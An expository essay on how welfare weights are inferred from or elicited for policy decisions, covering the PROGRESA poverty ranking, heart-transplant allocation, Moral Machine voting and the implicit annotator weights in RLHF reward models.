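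For example, suppose three households have values of 2, 1 and 0. The household with the highest value has a 67% chance of being ranked first, and the second then has a 73% chance of beating the third. The ranking from highest value to lowest therefore has a probability of about 49%, while the reverse ranking has a probability of about 2%. If officials had produced the reverse ranking, the fit would move towards weights that raise the third household's value. For PROGRESA, the computer searches for the weights and βs that make the ranking of all 7,767 households most probable.

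### Why some characteristics can't affect the weights

This search has no unique answer if every characteristic that affects a household's benefit can also affect its weight. One analyst could set every β to zero and attribute the entire ranking to the weights, while another could attribute part of it to benefits. No one could tell from the data who was right.

Separating the two explanations requires an exclusion restriction, meaning that at least some characteristics must affect benefit without affecting how much officials value the household. Björkegren and colleagues use detailed measures of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. Two households may match on income, size and the other characteristics in the weights, but one may gain more from the grant because of its composition. The model gives both the same weight, so if the one that gains more tends to rank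 higher, that is evidence that the ranking rewards benefit. The model can then subtract the part of indigenous households' high rank that their greater benefit explains.

The economists argue that officials are unlikely to have valued a child's well-being differently because of the mix of men and women in the household. That is plausible, but officials used household structure to predict poverty. If households with a certain composition are more likely to be poor and also gain more from a grant, they will rank high because of their predicted poverty, and the model may wrongly attribute their rank to the larger benefit. The economists describe this general problem themselves, using "neediness" as the unmeasured characteristic. They also report that most results stay qualitatively the same when they change which characteristics can enter the weights.

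### The 1999 weights

The table gives the estimates in natural logarithms. A positive number means a higher rank or weight. The first column describes the ranking alone, and the second accounts for differences in benefit. The last two columns give the weights implied by a revised score from 2003 and the median answers from a survey of Mexican residents.

| Characteristic | 1999 ranking alone | Weights, 1999 | Weights, 2003 | Residents, 2023 |
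|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous head | 0.606 | −0.174 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Log income | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
| Each household member | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.015 |
| Each year of the head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |

Indigenous households ranked 60.6 log points higher than comparable households, a factor of about 1.8. Yet their implied weight is about 16% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 20% lower. Björkegren and colleagues report 17.4% because they read the logarithm of the weight, −0.174, directly as a percentage.

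A group can have a lower welfare weight and still rank higher because the estimated value of consumption, β₁, is 6.07, compared with 1 for receiving the grant at all. Suppose the grant raises log consumption by 0.24 in an indigenous household and by 0.09 in an otherwise similar one. If we ignore the effects on health and schooling, these benefits are worth 2.46 and 1.55 in the model. The indigenous household's lower weight reduces the value of its benefit by 16%, to 2.06, so it still ranks higher.

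The other weights favour disadvantaged households. Doubling a household's income lowers its weight by about 12%, and a household whose head finished middle school has about half the weight of one whose head did not. These weights add to the effect of the utility function, which already makes an extra peso more valuable to a poorer household, so the ranking favours the poor more than equal Pareto weights would. By contrast, the weights fitted to American taxes favoured the rich per unit of utility. The PROGRESA weights, though, cover only comparisons between families in poor villages.

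Families choose how much to consume and whether to send their children to school. If officials valued these choices as the families did, they would care only about giving families more money to spend, which α would capture. The high β₁ therefore implies that officials valued consumption more than the families did. The economists call this paternalism and suggest in VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) that officials may have worried that parents spent too little on their children. A simpler explanation is that the score used household composition to predict poverty, which could have inflated β₁.

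The estimates for health and schooling are imprecise. The article's text says both confidence intervals include zero, but the reported interval for missed school days runs from −1.33 to −0.03.

### The revised score and residents' views

The government changed the poverty score in 2003 to give higher priority to older and smaller households. Under the new score, the implied weight on indigenous households rose from 16% below the weight on other households to about 6% above it. The weight on low income fell by more than half relative to the weight on household size. Comparing the absolute sizes of the weights is less reliable because they depend on how much random error each ranking contains.

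Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 429 residents in 2023 to find out what the public wanted. Respondents chose between giving money to two households that differed in one respect. A respondent who is indifferent between giving 600 pesos per person to one household and 450 to the other gives the second household a weight one third higher. The median respondent gave indigenous households a slightly higher weight, consistent with the 2003 score but not the 1999 one. Respondents also put much less weight on education and household size than either score implied.

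The economists then calculated the rankings that other weights and values would have produced. With equal welfare weights and the same values for the three outcomes, indigenous households' advantage in the ranking would have grown from 61 log points to 199. Large households and those with less educated heads would have lost their advantage. Average consumption would have been about 1.6% higher with the same number of recipients. A ranking that used the residents' values would have slightly improved the averages for all three outcomes. One that aimed only to reduce missed school days would have favoured richer and smaller households.

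Equal weights direct money to the households that benefit most, so households don't all have an equal chance of receiving a grant. For consumption, those that benefit most are often indigenous households, but for schooling they are richer ones.

### Results that depend on the method

The weight on indigenous households has changed sign between versions of this research. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2021), in *(Machine) Learning what Policymakers Value*, concluded that the programme valued indigenous households more than others. Their 2022 version, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, found the opposite.

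| Version | Households ranked | Unit of consumption | Form of the weights | Weight on indigenous households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 draft | 13,438 | Pesos | Added together | Higher by 0.116, with a standard error of 0.099 |
| 2022 preprint | 6,642 | Logarithm | Multiplied together | 11.7% lower |
| 2025 article | 7,767 | Logarithm | Multiplied together | About 16% lower |

The unit of consumption probably explains much of the reversal. A 20% rise is fewer pesos in a household that starts with less. Indigenous households appeared to gain less than others when consumption was measured in pesos, so only a higher weight could explain their high rank. When it was measured in logarithms, they gained more, and the weight fell. The 2021 draft also included many households without young children, so the unit was not the only difference. But the weight on indigenous households also turns positive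 in a version of the 2025 article's analysis that measures consumption in pesos.

The weight also turns positive in two other checks in the 2025 article. In one, the economists used only the final list of who was eligible, not the full ranking. In the other, they dropped the exclusion restriction and set β to 1 for a single outcome instead of estimating it. In the earlier example, with a β₁ of 1, the two households' benefits would be worth 1.24 and 1.09, a gap too small to explain much of the difference in rank. The negative weight therefore depends on the model's estimate that the ranking strongly rewarded gains in consumption, and that estimate depends on the exclusion restriction.

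The choice of statistical method for predicting benefits seems to matter less. The 2022 preprint used causal forests, a machine-learning method that can detect complicated patterns in who benefits, while the 2025 article mainly used ordinary regression. The results were similar when Björkegren and colleagues replaced the regression with causal forests, and also when they corrected for errors in the predicted benefits.

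Other findings have been more stable. The 2022 preprint also found lower weights for richer and better educated households and higher weights for larger ones. Its estimate for education was very imprecise because it measured education by whether the household head had finished high school, and only about 0.5% had. For the 2003 score, its estimated weight on indigenous households was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

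The comparison with public opinion has also changed. The preprint used a 2021 survey of 315 residents, whose answers implied a weight on indigenous households about 6% below that on others, with a standard error of about the same size. Björkegren and colleagues therefore found no clear conflict between the 1999 ranking and public opinion on this point until they used the 2023 survey. The earlier survey recruited computer users through an online panel, so it probably reached few people like those in PROGRESA's villages.

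It seems safe to conclude that a high rank for indigenous households does not prove favouritism. It is much less certain that the programme gave their welfare less weight.

### What the fit leaves out

The method gives no value to outcomes that nobody measured. For instance, PROGRESA may have helped families to invest, and officials may have cared about this. Omitting an outcome can change the conclusions. When Björkegren and colleagues left consumption out of the model, the estimates were close to those from the ranking alone, which would have led an analyst to conclude that the programme strongly favoured indigenous households.

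Omitting household characteristics causes a different error. If officials discriminate by race but the model includes only income, the fit may show a preference about income that reflects race. The economists therefore recommend including characteristics that might reveal prejudice as well as those officials say they use.

Officials may also have been wrong about who would benefit most. They had to design the score before the experiment could measure the program's effects, so they could only guess that indigenous households would gain more. If they believed that everyone would gain equally, their intended weights would be closer to the first column of the table, where indigenous households have a large advantage. The −0.174 combines what officials did with evidence they did not have, so it would be unfair to describe it as a deliberate decision to value indigenous people less.

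Families who received PROGRESA grants shared some of the money with neighbours. This would change the weights if grants to some kinds of household helped neighbours more than grants to others, but the experiment can only measure the average effect on neighbours.

### Auditing a programme or copying it

These problems are less serious if the weights are treated as open to debate. In an audit, an analyst estimates the weights implied by a programme and asks whether officials or the public would endorse them. If not, officials can change the programme. The VoxDev article suggests that campaigners could run audits too, for example of a proposed vaccine allocation, and present the results at a public hearing.

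Suppose an AI system instead learned the 1999 weights and used them as its objective in a future programme, allocating places at a clinic from which all households would benefit equally. Indigenous households ranked high in PROGRESA because their larger gains outweighed their lower weight. Their gains from the clinic would be no larger than anyone else's, so the system would rank them below otherwise identical households. It would do so because of a number that no official chose and that changes sign in some versions of the analysis.

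The fitted weights favour poorer households, so they would not carry income inequality into the new objective. They could still introduce an ethnic inequality that was not visible in the original ranking. Björkegren and colleagues avoid this in their proposals for future programmes by using the method to compare a draft policy with the values that officials or residents state.

In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) hope an algorithm could learn a welfare function from past decisions, either to understand an official's idea of fairness or to imitate a successful official in new situations. They prove results about how many decisions the algorithm would need.

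### How many decisions a learner needs

PROGRESA's model assumes that officials add up weighted utilities. Pardeshi and colleagues also let the learner find out how much an official dislikes inequality. They assume that the official ranks policies by a weighted power mean,

M = (w₁u₁ᵖ + w₂u₂ᵖ + … + w_d u_dᵖ)^(1/p),

where d is the number of people, their utilities are positive and the weights add up to 1. If p is 1, this is the ordinary weighted sum. As p approaches 0 it becomes weighted Nash welfare, and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes max-min welfare. A lower p therefore means a stronger preference for equality.

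For example, one policy gives two people utilities of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. With equal weights, the policies are equally good when p is 0.5, so an official who chooses the second policy must have a p below 0.5. But if the weights are unknown, the official could also be a weighted utilitarian, with a p of 1, who gives the first person a weight below 0.375. A single choice doesn't show whether the official dislikes inequality or favours the second person.

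When the weights are known, the number of comparisons the learner needs grows only with the logarithm of d. The proof uses the fact that, as p rises, the official's preference between two policies can switch only a limited number of times, roughly in proportion to d. With n comparisons, the switching points divide the possible values of p into about nd ranges, up to a constant factor. The official's answers can therefore form only about nd different patterns, out of the 2ⁿ that n yes-or-no answers could form. Once n reaches around log d, 2ⁿ is much larger than nd, so a function that fits all the answers is unlikely to do so by luck.

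When the weights are unknown, the number of decisions needed grows with d log d, where d is the number of people, because the learner must also find a weight for each person. In a country of 100 million people, log d is about 27 (using base 2), while d log d is about 2.7 billion. These figures leave out constant factors, but no government makes billions of comparable decisions. The PROGRESA study avoids this problem by basing the weights on five characteristics instead of fitting one for each household.

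If the official makes mistakes, so that each recorded comparison has a probability ρ of being wrong, the number of comparisons needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)². This factor is about 1.6 when 10% of comparisons are wrong and 25 when 40% are. Pardeshi and colleagues also analyse a more realistic model in which officials make more mistakes when two policies are nearly equally good.

These results guarantee that the learner will predict the official's choices almost as well as the best function in the family, provided that new cases resemble the old ones. This supports imitation in a familiar setting but gives no assurance in other domains, where the authors also propose using it. Understanding an official is harder still, and the results don't guarantee correct weights, because different combinations of weights and p may predict the same choices.

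The theory also assumes that the learner already knows everyone's utilities. In PROGRESA, estimating benefits required a large experiment and caused much of the disagreement between versions. Pardeshi and colleagues tested their algorithm on utilities estimated for 18 people involved in a food-donation service, including donors, volunteers and recipients. They chose a value of p and a set of weights, generated noisy decisions from these, and checked whether the algorithm could recover both. Its estimates improved with more data and less noise, but those of p were less stable when p was negative. The test shows that the method can work when the assumptions hold, but it did not involve the decisions of a real official, whose welfare function might not be a power mean.

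The paper acknowledges that imitation raises ethical questions if the model is wrong, and argues that restricting the model to power means reduces the risk. The restriction excludes some strange rules but still allows prejudice, because power means can use any set of non-negative weights.

Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, proved that estimating weighted Nash welfare may require an arbitrarily large sample. For example, suppose a person with a weight of 0.01 has an average utility of either 0 or 0.0001. Nash welfare multiplies everyone else's contribution by 0 in the first case and by about 0.91 in the second. If the average of 0.0001 comes from a utility of 1 in one out of 10,000 observations and 0 in the rest, an analyst may need tens of thousands of observations to tell the two averages apart.

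A later paper, *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024), notes that the full range of power means can be used only if ratios of utility are comparable, so it must be meaningful to say that one person has twice as much utility as another. A sum needs only comparable differences in utility.

Log consumption, the measure in the PROGRESA study, doesn't meet this condition. Suppose one policy gives two people log consumption of 4 and 7, with consumption measured in pesos, and another gives them 5.2 and 5.5. With equal weights, Nash welfare favours the second policy, because the product of its two figures is 28.6, compared with 28 for the first. If consumption is measured in centavos, every figure rises by about 4.6 and Nash welfare favours the first policy. The sum favours the first policy in either unit. An algorithm that fitted p to such data could therefore produce a different estimate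 of how much an official dislikes inequality if the analyst recorded consumption in centavos instead of pesos.

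## Transplant allocation by averaged stakeholder priorities

Economists had to infer from a ranking how much weight PROGRESA's officials gave to each kind of household, because the officials never said. A planner can instead ask people what they want a programme to achieve. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) did this for donor hearts in the United States in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. They averaged the answers into a single objective and trained an allocation policy to maximise it.

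More than 100,000 Americans are waiting for an organ. The current rule for adult hearts sorts candidates into 68 tiers by medical urgency, blood type and distance from the donor, and within a tier, whoever has waited longest comes first. For lungs, officials have replaced tiers with a points score, and they are considering the same change for hearts. To help set the points, they ask volunteers which of two patient attributes, such as blood type or distance, should matter more.

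Zilberstein and colleagues object that such questions confuse means with ends. A volunteer can't easily tell how many deaths an extra point for distance would cause or prevent. In their own survey, the researchers ask about the results of the whole system and leave an algorithm to work out which patients should get hearts.

### What respondents compared

The researchers sent the survey to members of academic communities. Twenty-six people finished it, and 22 others stopped after an average of about eight questions.

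Each question showed two hypothetical sets of results, covering six outcomes:

- years of life gained per donor heart
- one-year survival among candidates who don't get a transplant
- the share of candidates who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for people from economically distressed communities
- the transplant rate for people who are hard to match because of their antibodies or blood type
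- the distance each heart travels

In one example, the second option offered 2,447 more years of life and 692 fewer waiting-list deaths a year, but 55 fewer transplants for people from distressed communities. Respondents chose an option or answered "too close to call".

### From answers to weights

The model assumes that each respondent's utility is a weighted sum of the six outcomes, each scaled from 0 to 1. Some restriction of this kind is necessary. If people could have any utility function in which more of a good outcome is never worse, the number of questions needed could grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

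Suppose there are only two outcomes, with weights w and 1 − w, and we want to find w from a respondent's choices. She first chooses between a gain of 0.1 on the first outcome and the same gain on the second. If she chooses the first, w is above 0.5. She then chooses between a gain of 0.1 on the first outcome and a gain of 0.3 on the second, which are equally good if w is 0.75. If she now chooses the second, w is between 0.5 and 0.75.

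With six outcomes, the algorithm keeps track of every set of weights that fits the answers so far. It finds a central point among them and asks the respondent to compare two options that would be equally good at that point, so either answer rules out many sets of weights. If up to 30 such questions don't settle the weights, the algorithm covers the remaining sets with a fine grid of candidates, has the respondent rank a random sample of them through further comparisons, and removes candidates that the ranking shows cannot be best.

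If the respondent has a linear utility and makes no mistakes, the estimated weights are guaranteed to be within a distance of 0.05 of the true weights, when both sets are scaled to length 1. The expected number of questions grows roughly with the square of the number of outcomes. The 26 respondents answered about 40 questions each on average, with a range of 17 to 74.

Real people make mistakes, so the researchers tested each fitted utility on ten more questions. The utilities predicted 76% of the answers, or 80% excluding "too close to call" responses. Accuracy rose to 91% when the researchers also counted wrong predictions as correct if the two options' fitted utilities were within 0.1 of each other. This allowance is generous, since some of the policies they later compare differ by much less than 0.1.

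Language models also predicted the answers of the 13 respondents who had explained their choices. The best language model got 79% right and the linear utilities got 82%, a difference of about four answers out of 130. This suggests that a weighted sum adequately describes these respondents' choices, but the sample is too small to show that it describes them better than a language model does.

### The policy trained on the average

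The researchers averaged the respondents' weights to get one objective. They then calculated the best possible allocation of hearts for January to March 2019, using knowledge of every donor and candidate who would arrive, and trained a neural network to imitate it without that foresight. The table compares the trained policy, in a simulation of April to December 2019, with the current rule and with a policy that always chooses the candidate predicted to gain the most life years.

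| Outcome | Range used for scaling | Mean weight | Current rule | Most life years first | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 5 to 22 | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 50% to 100% | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within one year | 40% to 100% | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 20% to 80% | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
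| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 20% to 80% | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0 to 1,000 | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Utility with the mean weights | | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 |

An allocation with perfect foresight would achieve a utility of 0.466. The paper's main result is that the trained policy achieves 95% of this maximum and the current rule 66%.

These percentages depend on where each scale starts. If the researchers had measured survival from 0% instead of 50%, with the same value per percentage point, every policy would have scored 0.28 higher. No ranking would have changed, but the current rule would have reached 79% of the maximum.

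About nine tenths of the trained policy's advantage over the current rule comes from life years. A policy optimized only for life years reaches 92% of the maximum without any data on people's values. The gain in life years may be smaller in practice, because the policies choose patients using predicted life years and the simulation also uses predictions to score the policies.

The respondents' other priorities mainly affect the choice between the last two policies. Compared with the policy that puts life years first, the trained policy yields 0.11 fewer life years per heart and raises the transplant rate for distressed communities by 5.4 percentage points.

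The weight of 0.09 on that rate has a large effect per patient because the group is small. The survey's example implies about 3,500 hearts a year and 1,000 candidates from distressed communities. One more transplant in this group raises its rate by 0.1 points, which adds 0.09 × 0.1/60 = 0.00015 to utility. One more year of life from one heart adds 0.37/(17 × 3,500), or about 0.0000062. Under the mean weights, giving a heart to someone from a distressed community instead of another candidate is therefore worth about 24 years of life. If nothing else differed, the objective would favour a candidate from such a community who would gain one year of life over a candidate from elsewhere who would gain 20.

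Some respondents may accept this, and the survey did show them numbers of patients as well as percentages, but nobody asked them directly about such a choice. Questions about patients obscure the results for the system, as Zilberstein and colleagues complain, but respondents who are asked about the system can also overlook what happens to patients.

### How averaging chooses weights

Averaging also runs into the scale problem in Harsanyi's theorem. Weights of (3, 4) and (30, 40) describe the same preferences, so the researchers must decide how to scale each person's weights before averaging them.

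Suppose stakeholder A cares only about the first of two outcomes, so her weights are (1, 0), and stakeholder B has raw weights of (3, 4). We could scale each vector to length 1 or make each person's weights sum to 1.

| Scaling rule | A | B | Average | Priority of the first outcome over the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of 1 | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.4) | 2 to 1 |
| Sum of 1 | (1, 0) | (0.43, 0.57) | (0.71, 0.29) | 2.5 to 1 |

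The best policy might have changed even though nobody's judgement has. For example, a reform that improves the first outcome by 4 points and worsens the second by 9 fails at a priority of 2 to 1, because 2 × 4 is less than 9. It passes at 2.5 to 1, because 2.5 × 4 is more than 9.

The scaling rule sets the stakeholders' Pareto weights. It divides B's raw numbers by 5 in the first case and by 7 in the second, while A's stay the same, so B has less influence in the second. Making each person's weights sum to 1 favours people with a single concern. If there are six outcomes, and one person cares about only one of them while another cares equally about all six, switching to this rule from vectors of length 1 multiplies the first person's influence relative to the second's by √6, or about 2.4.

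The two scales are equivalent for one person's preferences but not for an average, though Zilberstein and colleagues call them equivalent. In their appendix, they average vectors of length 1 and acknowledge that this step "requires fixing a common normalization". They say they use both scales because different parts of the algorithm work with different ones.

The ranges in the policy table matter for the same reason. Suppose the researchers had used a range half as wide for the first outcome. B's weight on the full range would fall from 3 to 1.5, with no change in the trade-offs she accepts. If they then made each person's weights sum to 1, averaged them and converted the result back to the original range, the priority would be 3.5 to 1. Rescaling one person's utility can change how a sum of utilities ranks policies, but it doesn't change how Nash welfare ranks them.

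### When the average overrides a minority

An earlier project used averaging on a much larger scale. The Moral Machine is a website that presents visitors with 13 dilemmas per session about what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do, such as whether to kill its passengers or a group of pedestrians. Noothigattu and colleagues used about 18 million answers from 1.3 million people in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). They proposed estimating a vector of weights for each voter and averaging the vectors, so that a car could apply the result to new dilemmas.

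Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what this does to a minority. In their model, everyone within a group has the same preferences, all vectors have length 1, and the difference between two options is equally likely to point in any direction. Two groups then disagree on a share of choices proportional to the angle between their vectors. The average lies between the two vectors, and the minority wins a share of the disputes equal to

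(angle between the average and the majority) / (angle between the minority and the majority).

The more a minority disagrees with the majority, the smaller the share of disputes it wins. A 30% minority wins 28% of disputes if the groups' vectors are 60 degrees apart, 26% at 90 degrees, 13% at 150 degrees and 4% at 170 degrees. Only the direction of the average vector affects decisions, and when the groups are nearly opposed, the minority's vector mostly shortens the average and barely changes its direction.

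This is less of a problem for the heart study, which allows no negative weights. Everyone agrees that longer lives are better and longer journeys are worse, so no two respondents' weight vectors can be more than 90 degrees apart. In the Moral Machine, one voter can count a feature in an option's favour while another counts it against.

Feffer and colleagues also consider groups that misreport their preferences. In any stable outcome, where each group's report is its best response to the other's, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are 90 degrees apart, a majority of 70% can exactly cancel the minority's pull on the average by turning its report about 25 degrees away from the minority's position. If a minority of 30% is more than about 155 degrees from the majority, no stable outcome exists.

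The heart study's ban on negative weights limits such manipulation but doesn't prevent it. In the earlier example with vectors of length 1, B could claim to care only about the second outcome. The average would then give the two outcomes equal priority, which is closer to her real ratio of 3 to 4 than the 2 to 1 she gets by answering honestly.

Other voting rules have their own problems. Taking the median weight on each outcome would let the majority make every decision in this two-group model, even if everyone were honest. Using the preferences of one randomly chosen participant gives participants no reason to lie, and the minority's chance of deciding equals its share of the population. But this ignores everyone else's preferences, and it seems a strange way to decide who gets a heart. Feffer and colleagues suggest that combining voting with discussion may work better than voting alone.

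There is also a philosophical objection to treating any such result as ethical. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that people's preferences are facts about them and may rest on prejudice instead of equality or justice. The heart study partly guards against this because its six outcomes don't let respondents favour a race, for example. But the researchers and clinicians who chose the outcomes provided that safeguard, not the respondents.

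### Preferences about the objective itself

That choice of outcomes also prevents respondents from expressing some reasonable views. A weighted sum can't represent the view that no group's transplant rate should fall below 50%, whatever the gain elsewhere. In *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024) study a system in which people give their views on the objective as well as what they want for themselves.

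The main example divides goods among people who dislike inequality. The standard approach maximises the sum of people's utilities from their own shares. In the participatory approach, each person also reports how much she dislikes having less than others (α) and having more (β). The designer uses these reports and her average gaps with the people above and below her to calculate two penalties, subtracts them from her utility, and maximises the sum of the results.

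Suppose a divisible good is worth 10 to Ann and 8 to Bob. The standard approach gives it all to Ann, for a total utility of 10. If α and β are 0.1 for both people, the participatory total is

u_A + u_B − 0.2 × |u_A − u_B|.

Giving everything to Ann now scores 8. Dividing the good so that Ann and Bob each get a utility of 4.44 scores 8.89, so the designer divides it. This lowers total ordinary utility by 1.11 but raises the score, which includes their views on inequality, by 0.89. If the good were worth only 6 to Bob, dividing it to give them equal utility would score 7.5, and Ann would keep it all.

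Shirali and colleagues prove that the loss in ordinary utility grows at most in proportion to people's dislike of inequality and doesn't depend on how many people take part. The gain can be many times larger than the loss. But one person may bear most of the loss, and in the worst case her utility falls almost to 1/n of its former level, where n is the number of people.

The mechanism also rewards exaggeration. When the good is worth 6 to Bob, he gets nothing if he reports an α of 0.1. If he reports 0.2 instead, the 0.2 in the formula becomes 0.3, so the designer divides the good equally and his utility rises to 3.75. Shirali and colleagues discuss ways to elicit honest reports and warn about adversarial participants.

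Stakeholders can change the priorities that the designer adds up, but the designer still decides to weight them equally. If a stakeholder thinks the worst-off person should have priority, that view becomes one more term in a utilitarian sum. Letting people vote on the objective therefore still leaves the designer to choose a welfare function, now for combining their votes.

### Whose priorities count

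Elicitation still has advantages over inferring values from past decisions. The PROGRESA weights depended on a contested statistical assumption, whereas the heart researchers can publish a weight of 0.37 on life years and 0.09 on transplants for distressed communities, and anyone who disagrees can propose other numbers and ask for a new policy. Higher income also doesn't directly give people more influence, as it does in methods based on willingness to pay. But critics need to understand a weight to challenge it, so the researchers should also publish its consequences for individual patients, such as the exchange of one transplant for 24 years of life.

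The harder problem is who answers the questions, because everyone outside the sample has a weight of zero. Of the 26 respondents, 14 had doctorates, 15 lived in the Northeast and 16 were 35 or younger. Zilberstein and colleagues note that 26 is comparable to the number of large transplant centres in the country, but that does not show whether the respondents resemble the people those centres treat. Feffer (2023), in a summary of *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, likewise asks whose values a sample of stakeholders represents.

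An open invitation wouldn't necessarily help. Anyone can take part in the official exercises for setting points, so the results favour people who hear about them and have time to respond. An organised group could also recruit enough supporters to shift the average.

Respondents' opinions are also different from patients' welfare. Averaging respondents' priorities maximises their satisfaction with the system's results, while patients' lives count only as outcomes that respondents weigh. The study reports respondents' age, education, race and region, but not whether any of them had ever waited for a heart transplant.

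Patients' answers call for caution because a candidate who knows she is hard to match has an interest in a high weight on transplants for hard-to-match patients. But people who have never been on the list may badly misjudge what another year of waiting is like. It would be better to survey patients, clinicians and the public separately and train a policy on each group's weights. The choice of stakeholders would matter little if the policies were nearly the same, but if they differed, officials would have to defend whichever group's priorities they adopted.

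## Language models trained on pooled human comparisons

The heart study estimated each respondent's weights before averaging them. Developers of language models usually pool comparisons from many people instead, and fit one reward model as if a single person had given all the answers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this imaginary person a "mythical user". Fitting the model this way gives each real person an implicit weight that nobody chose.

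### From comparisons to a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As far as aggregation is concerned, it has three steps:

1. Annotators see a prompt and two answers, and pick the better answer.
2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives every possible answer a score.
3. The developer trains the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

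The second step normally relies on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the model assumes that y beats another answer z with probability

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two answers with the same score each win half the time. An answer 2 points ahead wins 88% of the time, and one 6 points ahead wins 99.8%. This formula is PROGRESA's exploded logit with only two options, and the developer fits the scores the same way.

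The PROGRESA model used data that identified each household, so it could give each kind of household its own weight. A standard reward model takes the prompt and the answers as input but not the identity of the person comparing them, so it treats disagreement between people as random error around one shared opinion. Every comparison counts equally in the fit.

### The weights implied by the fit

Suppose 60 of 100 users each prefer answer A to answer B by 2 units of utility, and the other 40 each prefer B to A by 6. Choosing A is worth 120 units in total to the majority, and choosing B is worth 240 to the minority, so a planner with equal Pareto weights would choose B.

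Now let each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with her own utilities as the scores. Members of the majority pick A 88.1% of the time and members of the minority pick it 0.2% of the time. If everyone supplies the same number of labels, A wins

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.002 = 52.9%

of the pooled comparisons, so it gets the higher reward. The minority's stronger preference hardly helps, because a preference can at most make a person's choice certain. If the minority preferred B by 600 units instead of 6, A would still win 52.8% of comparisons.

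A gets the higher reward when people's chances of picking it average more than a half. A majority member's chance is 0.381 above a half, or 0.190 for each of her 2 units of utility. A minority member's chance is 0.498 below a half, or 0.083 for each of her 6 units. Giving each majority member about 2.3 times the Pareto weight of each minority member would therefore produce the same result, since A wins at any ratio above 2.

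These weights vary from question to question because they depend on how strong people's preferences are on each one. Harsanyi's formula gives each person a single weight for all outcomes, but pooled comparisons give a person the least weight per unit of utility on the questions that matter most to her.

Comparisons from less decisive annotators would preserve more information about how strongly people feel. If the same people chose as though every preference were a tenth as strong, the majority would pick A 55.0% of the time and the minority 35.4%. A would then win only 47.2% of comparisons, and B would get the higher reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent deployments take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward. This discards the information about strength, because a narrow win for A then looks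 the same as a unanimous one.

The weights also depend on how many labels each person supplies. Suppose the minority is still 40% of users but supplies only one label in five. A now wins 0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.002 = 70.5% of comparisons. Each member of the majority supplies 2.7 times as many labels as each member of the minority, which raises her weight per unit of utility to about 6 times that of a minority member. Even if annotators reported their exact utilities, the average label would still favour A, because 0.8 × 2 is more than 0.2 × 6.

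Training the language model can then turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in how often the model gives each answer. With equal label volumes, A's reward is 0.12 higher than B's. In the idealised version of the third step, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(kr), where r is its reward and k measures how hard the developer optimises. If the original model gave A and B equally often, the trained model would give A 76% of the time with a k of 10 and 99.7% of the time with a k of 50.

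### Ranking by Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that when there are more than two answers, pooled Bradley–Terry learning ranks them in the same order as their Borda counts. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each answer by the average rate at which it beats the others. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments.

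The result describes an idealised fit to one prompt. In Halpern and colleagues' version, the developer knows, for each pair of answers, the exact share of people who prefer one to the other, can give each answer any score independently of the rest, and draws both answers in a comparison from the same distribution. The best-fitting scores must also be finite.

The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change in the score of answer y cannot make the data more probable. This requires the model's predicted win rate for y, averaged over opponents, to equal its actual average win rate:

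Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher average win rate must have a higher score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if annotators always pick the answer they like better, an answer's Borda count is the average, across annotators, of the share of answers each annotator likes less than it. In effect, the fit converts everyone's utilities to percentiles before adding them up. Like relative utilitarianism, this gives everyone a scale of the same length, but it also discards the size of the gaps between answers.

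Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. The company trains it on comparisons from its customers, say 80% of whom have high incomes. These customers slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. For the other 20%, knowing about the grant may determine whether they can afford college. Most of the comparisons favor leaving the grant out, so the chatbot learns not to mention it. The labels aren't weighted by income, but the objective still favors high-income customers because they supply most of the comparisons.

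Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit still ranks answers by average utility if people's disagreements behave like random noise with the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because the disagreement concerns one kind of answer and follows income. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, no matter how many there are, because the same data can come from a population that is almost indifferent or from one with strong, opposed preferences.

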